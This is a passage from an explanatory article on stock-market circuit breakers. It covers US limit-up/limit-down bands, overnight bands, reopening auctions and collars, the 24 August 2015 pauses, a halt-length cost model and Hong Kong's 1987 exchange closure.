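| 10:00:20 | The best offer drops to $47.50, and a limit state begins | $50.00 | $47.50 | $52.50 |
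| 10:00:29 | Buyers take every share on offer at $47.50 | $49.20 | $46.74 | $51.66 |
| 10:00:50 | The best offer drops to $46.74, and a second limit state begins | $49.20 | $46.74 | $51.66 |
| 10:01:05 | Shares remain on offer at $46.74, and a trading pause begins | none | none | none |
| 10:06:05 | The stock reopens at $46.00 | $46.00 | $43.70 | $48.30 |

The first limit state clears after nine seconds. Most trades in the previous five minutes were near $50 and some were much lower, so the average in this example is $49.20. The lower band moves down to $46.74, which lets the price fall another 76 cents before it reaches the band again. A limit state can therefore clear without the price recovering, once buyers accept the price at the band.

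During the second limit state, buyers take some of the shares at $46.74, but others are still on offer after 15 seconds, so the listing exchange pauses the stock. The reopening auction can set a price outside the old bands because the plan exempts opening, reopening and closing auctions. Without that exemption, the stock could not reach a new level through the pause. Here the auction sets a price of $46.00, 8 percent below where the stock started.

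### A moving reference and a fixed one

After the pause, the bands re-center on the reopening price. For the first five minutes, the processor averages only the trades since reopening, including the auction, so the trades at $50 no longer count. If the price fell again, the next limit state would begin at $43.70.

A market-wide trigger doesn't move this way. If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 the day before, Level 2 stays at 5,220 wherever the index reopens after a Level 1 halt. If the market-wide rule re-centered instead and trading resumed at 5,550, the next 7 percent trigger would be at about 5,162, slightly lower than the actual Level 2. The rules would differ more after the second halt, because the actual rule has only the Level 3 closure left, whereas a re-centering rule could keep halting and reopening the market at ever lower prices.

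A single stock can pause repeatedly, because LULD has no limit on the number of pauses in a day and no price at which trading ends for the day. If a Tier 1 stock hit its lower band, paused and reopened at the band price ten times in a row, it would lose about 40 percent of its value. The ten cycles would take at least 52 and a half minutes, since each includes 15 seconds in a limit state and a five-minute pause. LULD therefore slows a fall but does not limit its size. The five-minute pause prevents very rapid stopping and restarting, but a volatile stock can still spend much of a morning paused.

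Re-centering can also slow a recovery. Suppose the $50 stock fell because of a false rumor, and the company denies it just after the stock reopens at $46.00. Buyers would now pay $50 again, but the upper band is at $48.30. The best bid would rise to that band and could start a new limit state. The stock might have to go through another pause before returning to the price it had ten minutes earlier. The market-wide rule has no upper trigger, so it doesn't limit how fast the S&P 500 can rebound.

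Each design suits its purpose reasonably well. There is often a good reason for a single stock to fall 30 percent in a day, such as a failed drug trial, and fixed triggers would either keep the stock closed or stop working once its price had passed them. A fall of that size in the whole market is far rarer and may threaten banks and clearing houses, so closing for the day is easier to justify. The weakness of moving bands was clearest on 24 August 2015, when many securities paused repeatedly, and the exchanges later changed how stocks reopen.

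### How often stocks reach their bands

In 2025 the LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 trading pauses, or 11.1 pauses for every 100 limit states. About 89 percent of limit states therefore cleared without a pause. This figure is approximate because it comes from annual totals rather than from tracking each limit state, and because exchanges can also declare pauses in straddle states.

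| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22% |
| Pauses per 100 limit states | 11.7 | 11.1 | |

The low ratio is good evidence for the 15-second wait. If every limit state had immediately led to a pause, there would have been more pauses, though fewer than nine times as many, because some stocks enter several limit states in quick succession and a paused stock can't enter another.

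Single-stock pauses are routine, unlike market-wide halts. The median day in 2025 had 37 pauses, mostly in smaller companies. Tier 2 stocks priced at $3.00 or more, not counting funds, accounted for about 65 percent of all pauses but only 41 percent of the securities. The roughly 1,000 large-company stocks in Tier 1 together had about 20 limit states a day and, on average, less than one pause. Their bands are half as wide as those of most Tier 2 stocks, but their order books are usually much deeper, so a gap at the band fills quickly.

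About 16 percent of limit states occurred in the first 15 minutes of trading, which make up less than 4 percent of the session. Only about 3 percent occurred in the last 25 minutes, which make up more than 6 percent. The doubled bands near the close probably explain part of the lower share then, since many stocks have to move twice as far to reach them.

The committee concluded that the 2025 figures gave no reason to change the bands. The figures show that the system filters out most brief disturbances, but not whether the remaining pauses helped, because a count of pauses doesn't show what prices would have done without them. The growth in limit states also deserves a closer look than the committee gave it. The average number of midday limit states in Tier 2 stocks priced at $3.00 or more, again excluding funds, rose from 127 to about 202 a day, while the average volatility of Tier 2 stocks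 hardly changed.

### Overnight trading and Amendment 27

LULD's daytime bands apply only during the regular session. This mattered less while exchanges were closed overnight and only private venues, called alternative trading systems, handled orders. Most of these venues reject any order more than 20 percent away from a single fixed price. In 2026, as several exchanges prepared to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, they proposed an amendment to the LULD plan to add protections for the new hours. The SEC received no comments and approved the amendment on 5 August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

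The amendment sets price bands for trading from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. Eastern Time. Unlike the daytime bands, they stay fixed during the session. Each listing exchange calculates them from the day's official closing price and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and drops to $46 after poor results that evening, it can trade overnight between $36.80 and $60.00. The exchanges chose to use two prices because companies often publish news after the close, which can quickly make the closing price outdated.

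Each band must also be at least $3.00 from its reference price if the stock closed at $1.00 or more, and at least $1.00 from it if the stock closed lower. The exchanges set these minimums to keep the bands for cheap stocks from becoming too narrow. But the $3.00 minimum gives a $5 stock a range of $2 to $8, and a stock that closes at $3.00 and stays there has a lower band of zero, so the cheapest stocks have a limit on overnight rises but none on falls.

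There are no automatic pauses overnight. If sellers push a stock to its lower band, exchanges refuse trades at lower prices. The listing exchange may choose to halt the stock, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the stock then cannot reopen until the overnight session ends at 4:00 a.m. Such a halt can last up to seven hours, while the daytime rule aims for five minutes. According to the SEC's notice, the exchanges accepted this because they expected too few overnight buyers and sellers for a reopening auction to work, and did not yet have enough information to design another method.

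The bands end at 4:00 a.m. because companies often release results before the regular session, and the exchanges did not want the previous day's prices to constrain trading on that news. This leaves the hours from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. without LULD bands, even though trading is often thin then too.

The exchanges had little evidence for choosing 20 percent beyond the practice of the private venues. They studied data from one venue, Blue Ocean, and estimated that the bands would affect about one security a day on average and none in the S&P 500. Blue Ocean already rejected orders beyond 20 percent, so the exchanges had to count prices that moved 18 percent instead. They acknowledged that the data left out rejected orders, which are the ones the bands would block.

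Overnight trading began on schedule at 9:00 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. Lyudvig (2026), in *23/5 Trading Goes Live as Exchanges Compete for Overnight Liquidity*, counted five exchanges at the launch. The exchanges had planned for the bands to take effect the same evening, but they wrote in the letter submitting the proposal, Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), that the amendment was not a prerequisite for opening overnight.

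On the first night, S&P 500 stocks traded less between Sunday evening and Monday's regular opening than in the early-morning sessions alone on the previous Thursday and Friday, according to MarketWatch's *How 23/5 stock trading is going* (2026). Associated Press' *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026) reported that overnight trading through brokerages and banks had made up only 0.8 percent of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few orders, one large sale can move a price a long way. That is a good reason to have price bands, but it also makes their width hard to set.

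The fixed bands are the first phase. The exchanges intend to study how these bands perform and propose replacements in time to introduce them by the fourth quarter of 2027. They expect the new bands to move during the night, so that a stock stuck at a band for a long time can eventually trade beyond it. They also expect to change the 20 percent width, possibly to something narrower.

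## Reopening auctions and staged restarts

Unlike overnight halts, halts during the day normally end with a reopening auction, which restarts trading with a single batch trade at one price.

An exchange could resume continuous trading as soon as a pause ends, without holding an auction. The first orders would then meet a nearly empty order book, the same condition in which many pauses begin. A poor restart can cause whipsaw (a sharp price move followed quickly by a sharp reversal) or repeated stopping and restarting. US exchanges had a severe case on 24 August 2015, when they declared 1,278 pauses. Much of the present auction procedure dates from the changes they made afterward.

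### How orders gather during a halt

Traders can still submit orders while trading is halted. During a market-wide halt, the NYSE accepts new market orders, displayed limit orders and auction-only orders, and it lets traders cancel waiting orders. It removes hidden orders, which traders use to conceal how much they want to buy or sell. If a stock is listed on another exchange, the NYSE group's exchanges forward market orders to that exchange and reject most other new orders, so buyers and sellers collect on the listing exchange.

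As orders arrive, the listing exchange publishes a running forecast of the auction. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2017) describes the forecast at NYSE Arca, an all-electronic exchange that lists most US exchange-traded funds. The forecast includes the price at which the most shares would trade if the auction ran immediately, the number of shares that would trade, and the imbalance, which is the number left over on the larger side. It lists leftover market orders separately, because those traders have agreed to accept any price and still have nobody to trade with. The 2017 changes added the range of permitted prices and a signal for whether the auction could currently complete.

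After a market-wide halt, Nasdaq publishes imbalances for the full 15 minutes, while Cboe opens its quoting period only for the last five, according to the CTA Plan. The longer period gives investors more time to respond. Someone who sees 40,000 shares for sale without a buyer can enter an order to buy them, as the Brady task force had hoped in 1988. NYSE Arca created the imbalance offset order for this purpose. It trades only in the reopening auction and only against an imbalance on the other side, so an investor can help balance the auction without taking part in the continuous trading that follows.

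In the last five seconds before a scheduled auction, NYSE Arca holds cancellation requests until the auction is over and rejects auction-only orders that would enlarge the imbalance or create a new one. It still accepts ordinary orders, but they trade in the auction only if they reduce the imbalance. Without these restrictions, a large buyer could make the forecast look healthy for almost the whole pause and then cancel its order just before the auction.

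### An auction with six orders

The $50 stock in the earlier example paused at 10:01:05 and reopened five minutes later at $46.00. Suppose these six orders were waiting when the pause ended.

| Order | Side | Shares | Price limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | 200 | $47.00 or less |
| B | Buy | 300 | $46.00 or less |
| C | Buy | 400 | $45.00 or less |
| D | Sell | 300 | None (market order) |
| E | Sell | 300 | $46.00 or more |
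| F | Sell | 300 | $46.50 or more |

For each possible price, the exchange adds up the shares buyers would buy and, separately, the shares sellers would sell. The smaller total is the number of shares that can trade at that price.

| Price | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Shares that trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45.00 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| $45.50 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| $46.00 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| $46.50 | 200 | 900 | 200 |
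| $47.00 | 200 | 900 | 200 |

The clearing price is $46.00 because the most shares trade at that price. At $45.99, E would not sell and only 300 shares would trade, while at $46.01, B would not buy and only 200 would trade.

All 500 shares trade at $46.00, even though A would have paid $47.00 and D would have accepted any price. D's market order has priority over E's limit order, so E sells only 200 shares. E's remaining 100 shares, which the exchange would have published as the imbalance, go into the order book for continuous trading.

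In continuous trading, the result would have depended on who arrived first. If D's order had come in when C's bid was the only one in the book, D would have sold all 300 shares at $45.00. If A and E had arrived a second later, the next trade would have been at $46.00 or more, a jump of over 2 percent without any news about the company.

An auction can still lack enough buyers. If D had wanted to sell 1,000 shares, the bids for 900 shares would not have covered the order at any price, so NYSE Arca would have postponed the auction.

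### Collars and extensions

The exchange also postpones the auction if the clearing price falls outside the auction collar, the price range in which a reopening auction may complete. The exchanges that run electronic reopening auctions agreed on common collars and extensions, which the SEC approved for NYSE Arca in January 2017. The NYSE describes the same basic procedure, in which the pause continues and the collar widens every five minutes.

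After a single-stock pause, the collar depends on which price band triggered the pause. According to the SEC's summary of the agreement, when selling pressure pauses a stock priced above $3.00, the lower collar is 5 percent below the lower band and the upper collar equals the upper band. Buying pressure produces the mirror image. For stocks at $3.00 or less, the 2017 rule uses 15 cents instead of 5 percent. Each extension widens the collar by the same amount, but only on the side of the pressure, and the pause can be extended any number of times.

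The example stock got stuck at its lower band of $46.74, with the upper band at $51.66. Five percent of $46.74 is about $2.34, so the first lower collar was $44.40. The $46.00 clearing price was inside the collar, so the stock reopened on schedule. Suppose instead that the company announced very poor results during the pause and the waiting orders would clear at $39.50.

| Time | Collar | Clearing price | Result |
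|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06:05 | $44.40 to $51.66 | $39.50 | First extension |
| 10:11:05 | $42.06 to $51.66 | $39.50 | Second extension |
| 10:13:20 | $39.72 to $51.66 | $40.60 | Auction completes |

In this example, new buyers arrive at 10:13:20 and raise the clearing price to $40.60, inside the widened collar. The first extension must last the full five minutes, but later ones can end as soon as the price is inside the collar and no market orders are left over, so the exchange doesn't have to wait until 10:16:05. The new price bands run from $38.57 to $42.63.

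The stock has lost almost 19 percent with a single pause of just over 12 minutes. If the exchange had reopened it near $44.40 with most of the sellers still waiting, their orders would probably have pushed the price down to a new lower band at about $42.18, and trading would have paused again.

Widening only one side of the collar helps the price recover when a correction arrives before the restart. If the company denied a false rumor during the pause, buyers could take the stock straight back to $50.00 in the auction, because the upper collar would still be at $51.66. If the denial came just after the restart, the rebound would hit the new upper band, as in the earlier example.

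In terms of hysteresis, the collar adds a restart condition to the minimum hold time. With only the five-minute pause, trading would restart regardless of the orders. With a collar, trading stays stopped until buyers and sellers can meet at a permitted price, but the range of permitted prices grows every five minutes. A large price move therefore leaves more time for opposing orders to arrive.

After a market-wide halt, the 2017 rule sets the collar 5 percent above and below the stock's last price. Nasdaq proposed collars that widen faster for other trading halts, such as those for company news. According to the SEC, these would start 10 percent either side of a reference price, widen by another 10 percentage points after five minutes, and then widen by 20 points at a time. For a reference price of $50, the first three ranges would be $45 to $55, $40 to $60 and $30 to $70. Wider steps suit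 company news because it can justify a very different price.

The NYSE's main exchange relies more on people. Each stock has a designated market maker, a modern counterpart of the specialists of 1987, who can run the reopening auction electronically or by hand. The market maker chooses a price that fills every market order and every limit order priced better than the auction price. Reopening this way may take longer than the scheduled halt, but it lets someone who knows the stock look for buyers before setting the price.

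### The listing exchange goes first

Trading resumes on the other exchanges once the listing exchange's auction has set a price and the new price bands have been published. The NYSE's options markets open the related options only after the listing exchange has displayed a quote and reported a trade within it.

The LULD plan, which Nasdaq reprinted in its 2026 letter, also requires the processor to publish the auction's reference price, its collars and the number of extensions. This lets traders on every exchange see why a stock is still closed and how far the range has widened.

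After a market-wide halt, FINRA normally waits for the listing exchange to reopen a stock before allowing off-exchange trading in it. If the listing exchange has not reopened the stock 15 minutes after the halt was due to end, FINRA may allow off-exchange trading, provided at least one other exchange has started trading it. But the other exchanges also wait for the listing exchange, so this exception can rarely apply.

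The sequence is a partial example of a staged restart, a return to normal activity in steps that someone can delay or reverse. The listing exchange can delay the auction for as long as orders remain badly unbalanced. After the auction, though, the other exchanges can resume trading almost immediately, without anyone first checking whether trading on the listing exchange has stayed calm. The only way to reverse the restart is to pause the stock again.

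### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, Shanghai's main index fell 8.5 percent, and S&P 500 futures dropped to their 5 percent limit before US stocks opened. At 9:30 a.m. the SPY fund opened 5.2 percent below its Friday close, and by 9:35 it was down 7.8 percent. By 9:40 it had recovered past its opening price, according to an SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

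Many other funds fell much further. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the NYSE, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 320 exchange-traded products, about a fifth of the total, that dropped more than 20 percent below their previous close that day.

In the first half hour, market orders from investors accounted for 7.7 times as many shares in funds on NYSE Arca as they did on average in July. Many probably began as stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Meanwhile, in the opening minutes, the order books for exchange-traded products displayed over 90 percent fewer shares near the best prices than in normal periods.

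Some professional traders told the NYSE they had held back because they feared that a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with shares they had just bought. Others said they feared that exchanges would later cancel their trades as errors. Some automated trading systems had probably treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down.

The market-wide halt did not trigger because many NYSE stocks opened late, and the S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for each one until it opened. The published index therefore fell only 5.2 percent, while the value of SPY's holdings at live prices fell 8 percent, enough for a Level 1 halt. Without that halt, LULD had to handle a market-wide fall by pausing securities individually.

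There were 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. About 83 percent were in exchange-traded products, yet InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 80 percent of these products had no pauses. Seventy-nine securities paused at least five times each, accounting for 552 pauses, or 43 percent of the total.

Narrow auction collars probably contributed to the repeated pauses. Before the reforms, NYSE Arca's collars were 5, 2 or 1 percent, with the narrowest for securities above $50. Suppose a fund last traded at $60.00 and its waiting orders would clear at $50.00. A 1 percent collar would keep the auction price from falling below $59.40, and NYSE Arca had no automatic procedure for delaying the auction. The fund would reopen near $59.40 with most of its sell orders unfilled. Those orders could then push the price down to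 a 10 percent band at $53.46, and trading would pause again.

LULD's own bands also slowed the recovery. At the time, the bands were twice their normal width for the first 15 minutes of the day, and 50 pauses began at 9:45, when the bands narrowed. Prices could therefore fall further before a pause than they could later rise, which one market maker described as "elevator down" and "stairs up". A fund with a 20 percent band could fall from $50 to $40 before reaching the lower band. If it reopened at $40 after 9:45 and buyers rushed back, its band would be only 10 percent, so it would reach the upper band at $44. After another pause, it might reach the upper band again at $48.40.

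More than 60 percent of the day's pauses came at the upper band, so most of them interrupted rising prices. Of these upper-band pauses, 88 percent began after the bands had narrowed. For much of the morning the pauses delayed the rebound, although the system had been built after the Flash Crash to stop sudden collapses.

Some price bands were misplaced from the start. If a fund had no trade in its opening auction, the processor used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as the reference price. With a bid of $20 and an offer of $52, the midpoint would be $36. Even with a 20 percent band, the upper limit would be $43.20, so a fund worth $50 could not trade at its fair price.

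Trading could run without bands for a few milliseconds after an auction, because other exchanges could start as soon as they received the reopening price, without waiting for the processor to send new bands. Wilson and colleagues found 4,059 trades in 453 securities outside the bands immediately after openings and reopenings. In some cases the price dropped sharply during the gap and the security immediately paused again.

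There was some disagreement about how much the late NYSE openings had contributed. Traders often price a fund from the stocks it holds, and many of those stocks were not yet trading on their main exchange. Wilson and colleagues considered this a secondary factor at most. They pointed to QQQ, a large fund of Nasdaq stocks that traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although all of those stocks opened at 9:30. QQQ shows that a fund could be badly mispriced without late openings, but late openings may still have harmed funds that held NYSE stocks. The NYSE also had an interest in defending its own procedure.

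Auctions did not guarantee stable prices either. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell to more than 20 percent below their previous close soon after their opening auctions. An auction can balance only the orders that reach it in time, and in these stocks far more shares traded in the surge after the auction than in the auction itself.

### What the exchanges changed

NYSE Arca widened its opening collars within weeks and planned the same for reopenings, but changing the rules shared by all the exchanges took longer. Under the old LULD plan, any exchange could resume trading a stock ten minutes after a pause began if the listing exchange had not reopened it, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016). If a listing exchange took extra time to find buyers, the stock could therefore restart elsewhere without an auction.

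The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) removed the ten-minute rule, so the listing exchange now has time to use the extensions. Under the current rules, the $60 fund would stay paused while its collar widened, instead of reopening near $59.40 with thousands of shares still for sale.

The drawback of this protection is that investors now depend on the listing exchange, and a persistent imbalance can keep them from trading for much longer. Under the ten-minute rule, a slow auction on one exchange could not keep a stock closed everywhere. Wilson and colleagues conceded that longer pauses in stocks could also prolong the mispricing of funds that hold them. They still favored clearing imbalances first because they thought a more reliable reopening price would encourage market makers to return. One market participant told them that halts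 should be based on liquidity rather than time.

The amendment also required exchanges to wait for new price bands before resuming trading, which closed the gap between the reopening price and the new bands. An exchange that has the reopening price can calculate the bands itself while it waits for the processor, so a message delay of a few milliseconds doesn't leave trading unprotected.

A rarer gap arose when the listing exchange reopened a stock with no displayed bid or no displayed offer. There was then no midpoint from which to calculate bands, so the first trade could take place at any price for up to five minutes. The processor now calculates them from the band at which the stock had been stuck, which allows some further movement in the same direction while still limiting the price of the first trade.

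The 2017 auction rules also reduced traders' fear of cancelled trades. US exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was clearly an error. On 24 August, a market maker who bought a fund at $96.00 and sold it at $96.10 risked having only the purchase cancelled, after the price had returned to $103.00. Exchanges cancelled only about 20 trades that day, but traders could not know this in advance. NYSE Arca's members can no longer ask for a review of trades in a reopening auction. One of the two comment letters on the twelfth amendment noted that the error rules and the price bands still conflicted elsewhere.

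The exchanges dealt with the other faults separately. They had already proposed using the previous day's closing price as the reference price when a stock had no opening trade. Wilson and colleagues cited an analysis in which this eliminated 80 to 90 percent of the spurious pauses. The current LULD plan also no longer doubles the bands after the opening, so they don't narrow at 9:45.

A more ambitious proposal would have sent all orders that could trade immediately to the listing exchange during a pause. Wilson and colleagues argued that a larger auction would clear imbalances faster. The proposal would also have moved business from smaller exchanges to those with the most listings, including the NYSE's own, and brokers might have objected to losing control over where their orders traded. The twelfth amendment requires other exchanges to wait for the auction but does not require them to send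 their orders to it.

The SEC expected the exchanges to implement the amendment within six months of its approval in January 2017. According to the SEC, the exchanges later announced 20 November 2017 as the date for both the amendment and the new auction procedures. That was almost 27 months after the day that exposed the faults, a long time to leave known problems in an emergency mechanism.

### Korea's timed auction and Europe's random endings

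South Korea's exchange follows each 20-minute market-wide halt with a 10-minute auction at a single price, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Continuous trading therefore stops for 30 minutes, compared with at least 15 minutes after a US Level 1 or Level 2 halt.

The separate auction period gives traders ten minutes to respond to one another's orders after the initial shock. It also puts stocks on a common schedule, which should reduce the problem of 24 August 2015, when US funds were trading before many of the stocks they held. Both features should make an immediate reversal after the restart less likely. But a fixed period doesn't suit every stock, because orders may balance in two minutes for one and take twenty for another. The US extensions adapt better to each stock but make the restart less predictable.

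Many European exchanges interrupt trading in a single stock with a volatility auction. When the next trade's price would be too far from a reference price, the exchange stops continuous trading and collects orders for an auction. The auction ends at a random moment within a short window.

Uncertainty about the deadline discourages false orders. With a known deadline and no freeze, a trader who wanted to sell shares at an inflated price could enter a huge buy order, which would raise the published price and attract other buyers, and then cancel it just before the auction. The auction price would be too high or too low for the genuine orders, depending on who had reacted, and would probably reverse soon after trading resumed.

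Suppose the auction is equally likely to end at any moment in a 30-second window. A false order left in place for the first ten seconds has a one-in-three chance of trading, which could leave the trader with many unwanted shares. Cancelling before the window opens avoids this risk, but it gives others more time to notice and adjust their own orders.

NYSE Arca addresses the same problem by freezing cancellations for the last five seconds before an auction. If the auction is due at 10:06:05, a trader can still cancel a false order at 10:05:59, but from 10:06:00 nobody can withdraw an order. Other traders can add ordinary orders to fill the gap, but they cannot withdraw the ones they placed because of the false order. A random ending gives the trader no precise moment to aim for, but it does not help a stock with too few buyers. An exchange that uses a random ending therefore still needs a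 way to extend the auction when selling is as heavy as it was on 24 August.

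## How long a halt should last

An auction extension can lengthen a halt by a few minutes, but whoever writes the rule still has to choose a minimum length. The US minimum for a market-wide halt has fallen from an hour to 15 minutes since 1988. By contrast, exchange officials in Hong Kong in 1987 and London in 2022 used their own judgment to halt trading for days.

If a halt is too short, it ends before potential buyers have heard about the fall, checked the news and found the money to buy. Trading then resumes with the same sellers and few new buyers, and may soon stop again.

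A halt that is too long harms people who had no part in the fall. Investors can't sell shares to pay a debt. A fund that owns stocks and has sold index futures as a hedge needs both markets open, or it may be unable to use its gains in one to cover its losses in the other. Moser (1990) described this problem in *Circuit breakers* and added that a halt sends traders to whichever markets are still open. For example, when index futures reach a price limit and stop trading, some of the selling moves to the stock exchange, where it can worsen a shortage of buyers.

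The right length also depends on what people need to do during the halt. Moser recalls that in the second half of 1968, US stock exchanges closed every Wednesday because their back offices could not keep up with the paperwork for completed trades. The weekly closure let clerks catch up, which a fifteen-minute halt could not have done.

The prospect of a long halt can also change how people trade before it. In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) ran nine laboratory markets, each with eight traders, mostly master's students who earned about $30. Trading periods lasted three minutes. A large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds in three of the markets and for the rest of the period in another three. In the remaining three, trading never stopped. Prices strayed equally far from the asset's expected value under all three rules. But when a halt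 could end the period, people traded more per minute while the market was open, apparently to avoid losing their chance to trade. This suggests that traders respond differently to a pause and a closure, though the experiment was too brief to show whether a 15-minute halt is better than a 60-minute one.

### Buying without knowing the price

Falling prices should attract buyers by themselves, so it isn't obvious why stopping trade would attract more. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, offered an explanation based on uncertainty about the price at which an order will fill. The *Brady Report* (1988) lists both economists among the Brady task force's staff.

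Suppose a pension fund thinks a stock is worth $47. The last reported price is $45, but that report is several minutes old, and the fund doesn't know how many orders are ahead of its own. A market order might fill at $43, or at $49 if other buyers get there first. A limit order at $47 keeps the fund from paying more than that, but the fund must set the limit before it knows how many people are selling. If there are far more sellers than it expected, perhaps because they have heard bad news, the order will fill when the stock is no longer worth $47.

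The fund may sensibly wait. If many buyers do the same, the price drops well below what most of them think the stock is worth, and the next fill becomes even harder to predict. In Greenwald and Stein's models, neither type of order lets traders take account of all the information needed for the price to settle where supply meets demand. The pricing error grows with the size of the wave of orders.

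During a halt, the fund could check the published imbalance and the likely auction price before deciding whether it still wanted to buy at $47.

This argument supports a halt only while buyers are still learning something. A fifteen-minute halt with a published order imbalance may do more good than an hour-long halt without one. A halt won't help much if buyers already know the likely price but have no money. Greenwald and Stein claimed only that "properly designed and implemented" circuit breakers may help.

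### An illustrative cost model

A small model with invented numbers shows how the costs of a short halt and a long one combine. If a halt lasts t minutes, its total cost is

C(t) = t + 60 · exp(−t/10)

The first term is the cost of closure, which is one unit per minute. The second is the expected cost of having to halt again. It is 60 units if trading resumes immediately and halves about every seven minutes the market stays closed, as buyers and information arrive.

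The total is lowest when one more minute of closure adds as much loss as it prevents. Setting the derivative, 1 − 6 · exp(−t/10), to zero gives t = 10 · ln 6, or about 18 minutes. Replacing the 10 in the exponent with a larger number represents information arriving more slowly.

| Length of halt | Cost with 10 | Cost with 20 | Cost with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 minutes | 41.4 | 51.7 | 60.2 |
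| 15 minutes | 28.4 | 43.3 | 61.7 |
| 60 minutes | 60.1 | 63.0 | 82.1 |
| Best length | 18 minutes (27.9) | 22 minutes (42.0) | no halt (60.0) |

With the original numbers, five minutes is too short because the expected loss from another halt is still 36 units. An hour nearly eliminates that risk, but its last minute reduces the expected loss by only about as much as one second of closure adds. The exact length matters little between 12 and 25 minutes, where the total expected loss is at most about two units above the minimum.

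When information takes twice as long to arrive, the best halt lengthens from 18 to 22 minutes. If information arrives even more slowly, the best halt becomes shorter. With 40 in the exponent it is about 16 minutes, and with 60 it is zero, because each minute of waiting then does more harm than good. A designer therefore needs to know whether waiting will help at all before deciding how long to wait.

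In the model, the danger fades with time. In practice, it sometimes fades only after a particular event, such as a bank agreeing to lend to a broker who can't pay. If a 15-minute halt ends before then, the second term is still 60 and the total is 75, which is higher than without a halt. Closing until the problem is solved can still make sense, but only if reopening too early would do more damage than the whole closure.

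### A fixed time or a decision

Fixing the length of a halt in advance lets traders plan around it. A broker that knows trading will resume at 10:55 can arrange a loan to last until then. If officials decide during the halt when to reopen, traders have to guess, and may take every delay as a sign that the officials know something worse.

A fixed reopening time also leaves traders nothing to bargain over. During a closure, traders with losing positions may want more time to find money, while those on the winning side want to collect. If officials can choose when to reopen, and perhaps on what terms, both groups have a reason to lobby them. The officials may also have interests of their own, especially at an exchange run by its members.

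A fixed-length halt ends whether or not anyone has dealt with its cause. US exchanges partly address this with auction extensions, which prolong a halt while orders remain unbalanced, but the extensions depend only on whether orders balance. An auction can balance at a price that bankrupts several brokers, and the people responsible for the market may need longer than any reasonable fixed halt to prevent those failures.

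### Hong Kong, October 1987

Hong Kong's stock market fell 11 percent on Monday 19 October 1987, and news of a much larger fall in New York arrived early on Tuesday. Ronald Li, the chairman of the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong, told the Financial Secretary that he wanted to close for the rest of the week. The government doubted that the closure should last so long, but the exchange's governing committee met at 8:30 a.m. and suspended trading for four days. This account, by a committee under Ian Hay Davison that the government later appointed to review Hong Kong's exchanges, is reprinted in the Securities and Futures Commission's *The Closure of the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong*. The government later told legislators that the exchange had not needed permission, according to the British Foreign Office file *Minutes and Hansards of the Legislative Council of Hong Kong* (1987).

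The committee said it feared panic selling, disorder and bank runs. It was also worried about brokers' finances and a backlog of more than 250,000 unsettled deals, about a week's trading. A backlog is a good reason for a fixed-length closure, because staff can estimate how long clearing it will take.

The futures market was a harder problem. Officials acknowledged suspending trading to head off widespread defaults there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Brokers decry markets as a `bad joke'*. The futures exchange closed for the same four days. Traders who had bet on rising prices owed money after Monday's fall, and some defaulted. The clearing house demanded 382 million Hong Kong dollars, and 108 million was still unpaid at the end of the day. The corporation that guaranteed futures trades had only about 22.5 million in capital and reserves.

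If the guarantee failed, the damage would spread to stocks. Many of the winning traders had sold futures to hedge shares worth 5 to 6 billion Hong Kong dollars. Brokers warned that these traders would have to sell the shares if their futures gains went unpaid.

The bargaining began on Wednesday. Futures brokers proposed injecting 2 billion Hong Kong dollars into the guarantee corporation, half of it from the government, but the government refused. The chairman of the futures exchange then asked to settle all outstanding contracts at Monday's closing price. New York had crashed since that close, and settling at that price would have spared the losing traders any further losses. The government resisted this too.

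On Thursday it hired a London bank, Hambros, as its adviser, and over the weekend they arranged a loan of 2 billion Hong Kong dollars to the guarantee corporation. Half came from the government's Exchange Fund and the rest from the corporation's shareholders and futures brokers. The hedgers promised not to sell their shares before the end of the year unless they also closed out matching futures positions. Meanwhile, nearly all the companies that ran unit trusts, a kind of investment fund, had stopped letting investors withdraw their money.

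When the markets reopened on Monday 26 October, Hong Kong's main stock index, the Hang Seng, fell 33 percent in a day. The guarantee corporation warned that it would have to stop guaranteeing trades, which would have closed the futures exchange again. That evening the government and three banks arranged another 2 billion Hong Kong dollars. The corporation used 1.8 billion of the first sum and never needed the second.

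Other markets had kept trading all week and Hong Kong had to catch up, so the 33 percent fall does not prove that the closure made the crash worse. According to the FCO's *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1988), people in London's financial district told British officials they thought the total fall was similar to those elsewhere but considered the four-day closure a mistake. The FCO's *Stock Exchange Closure* (1988) concluded that the closure had damaged Hong Kong's image overseas.

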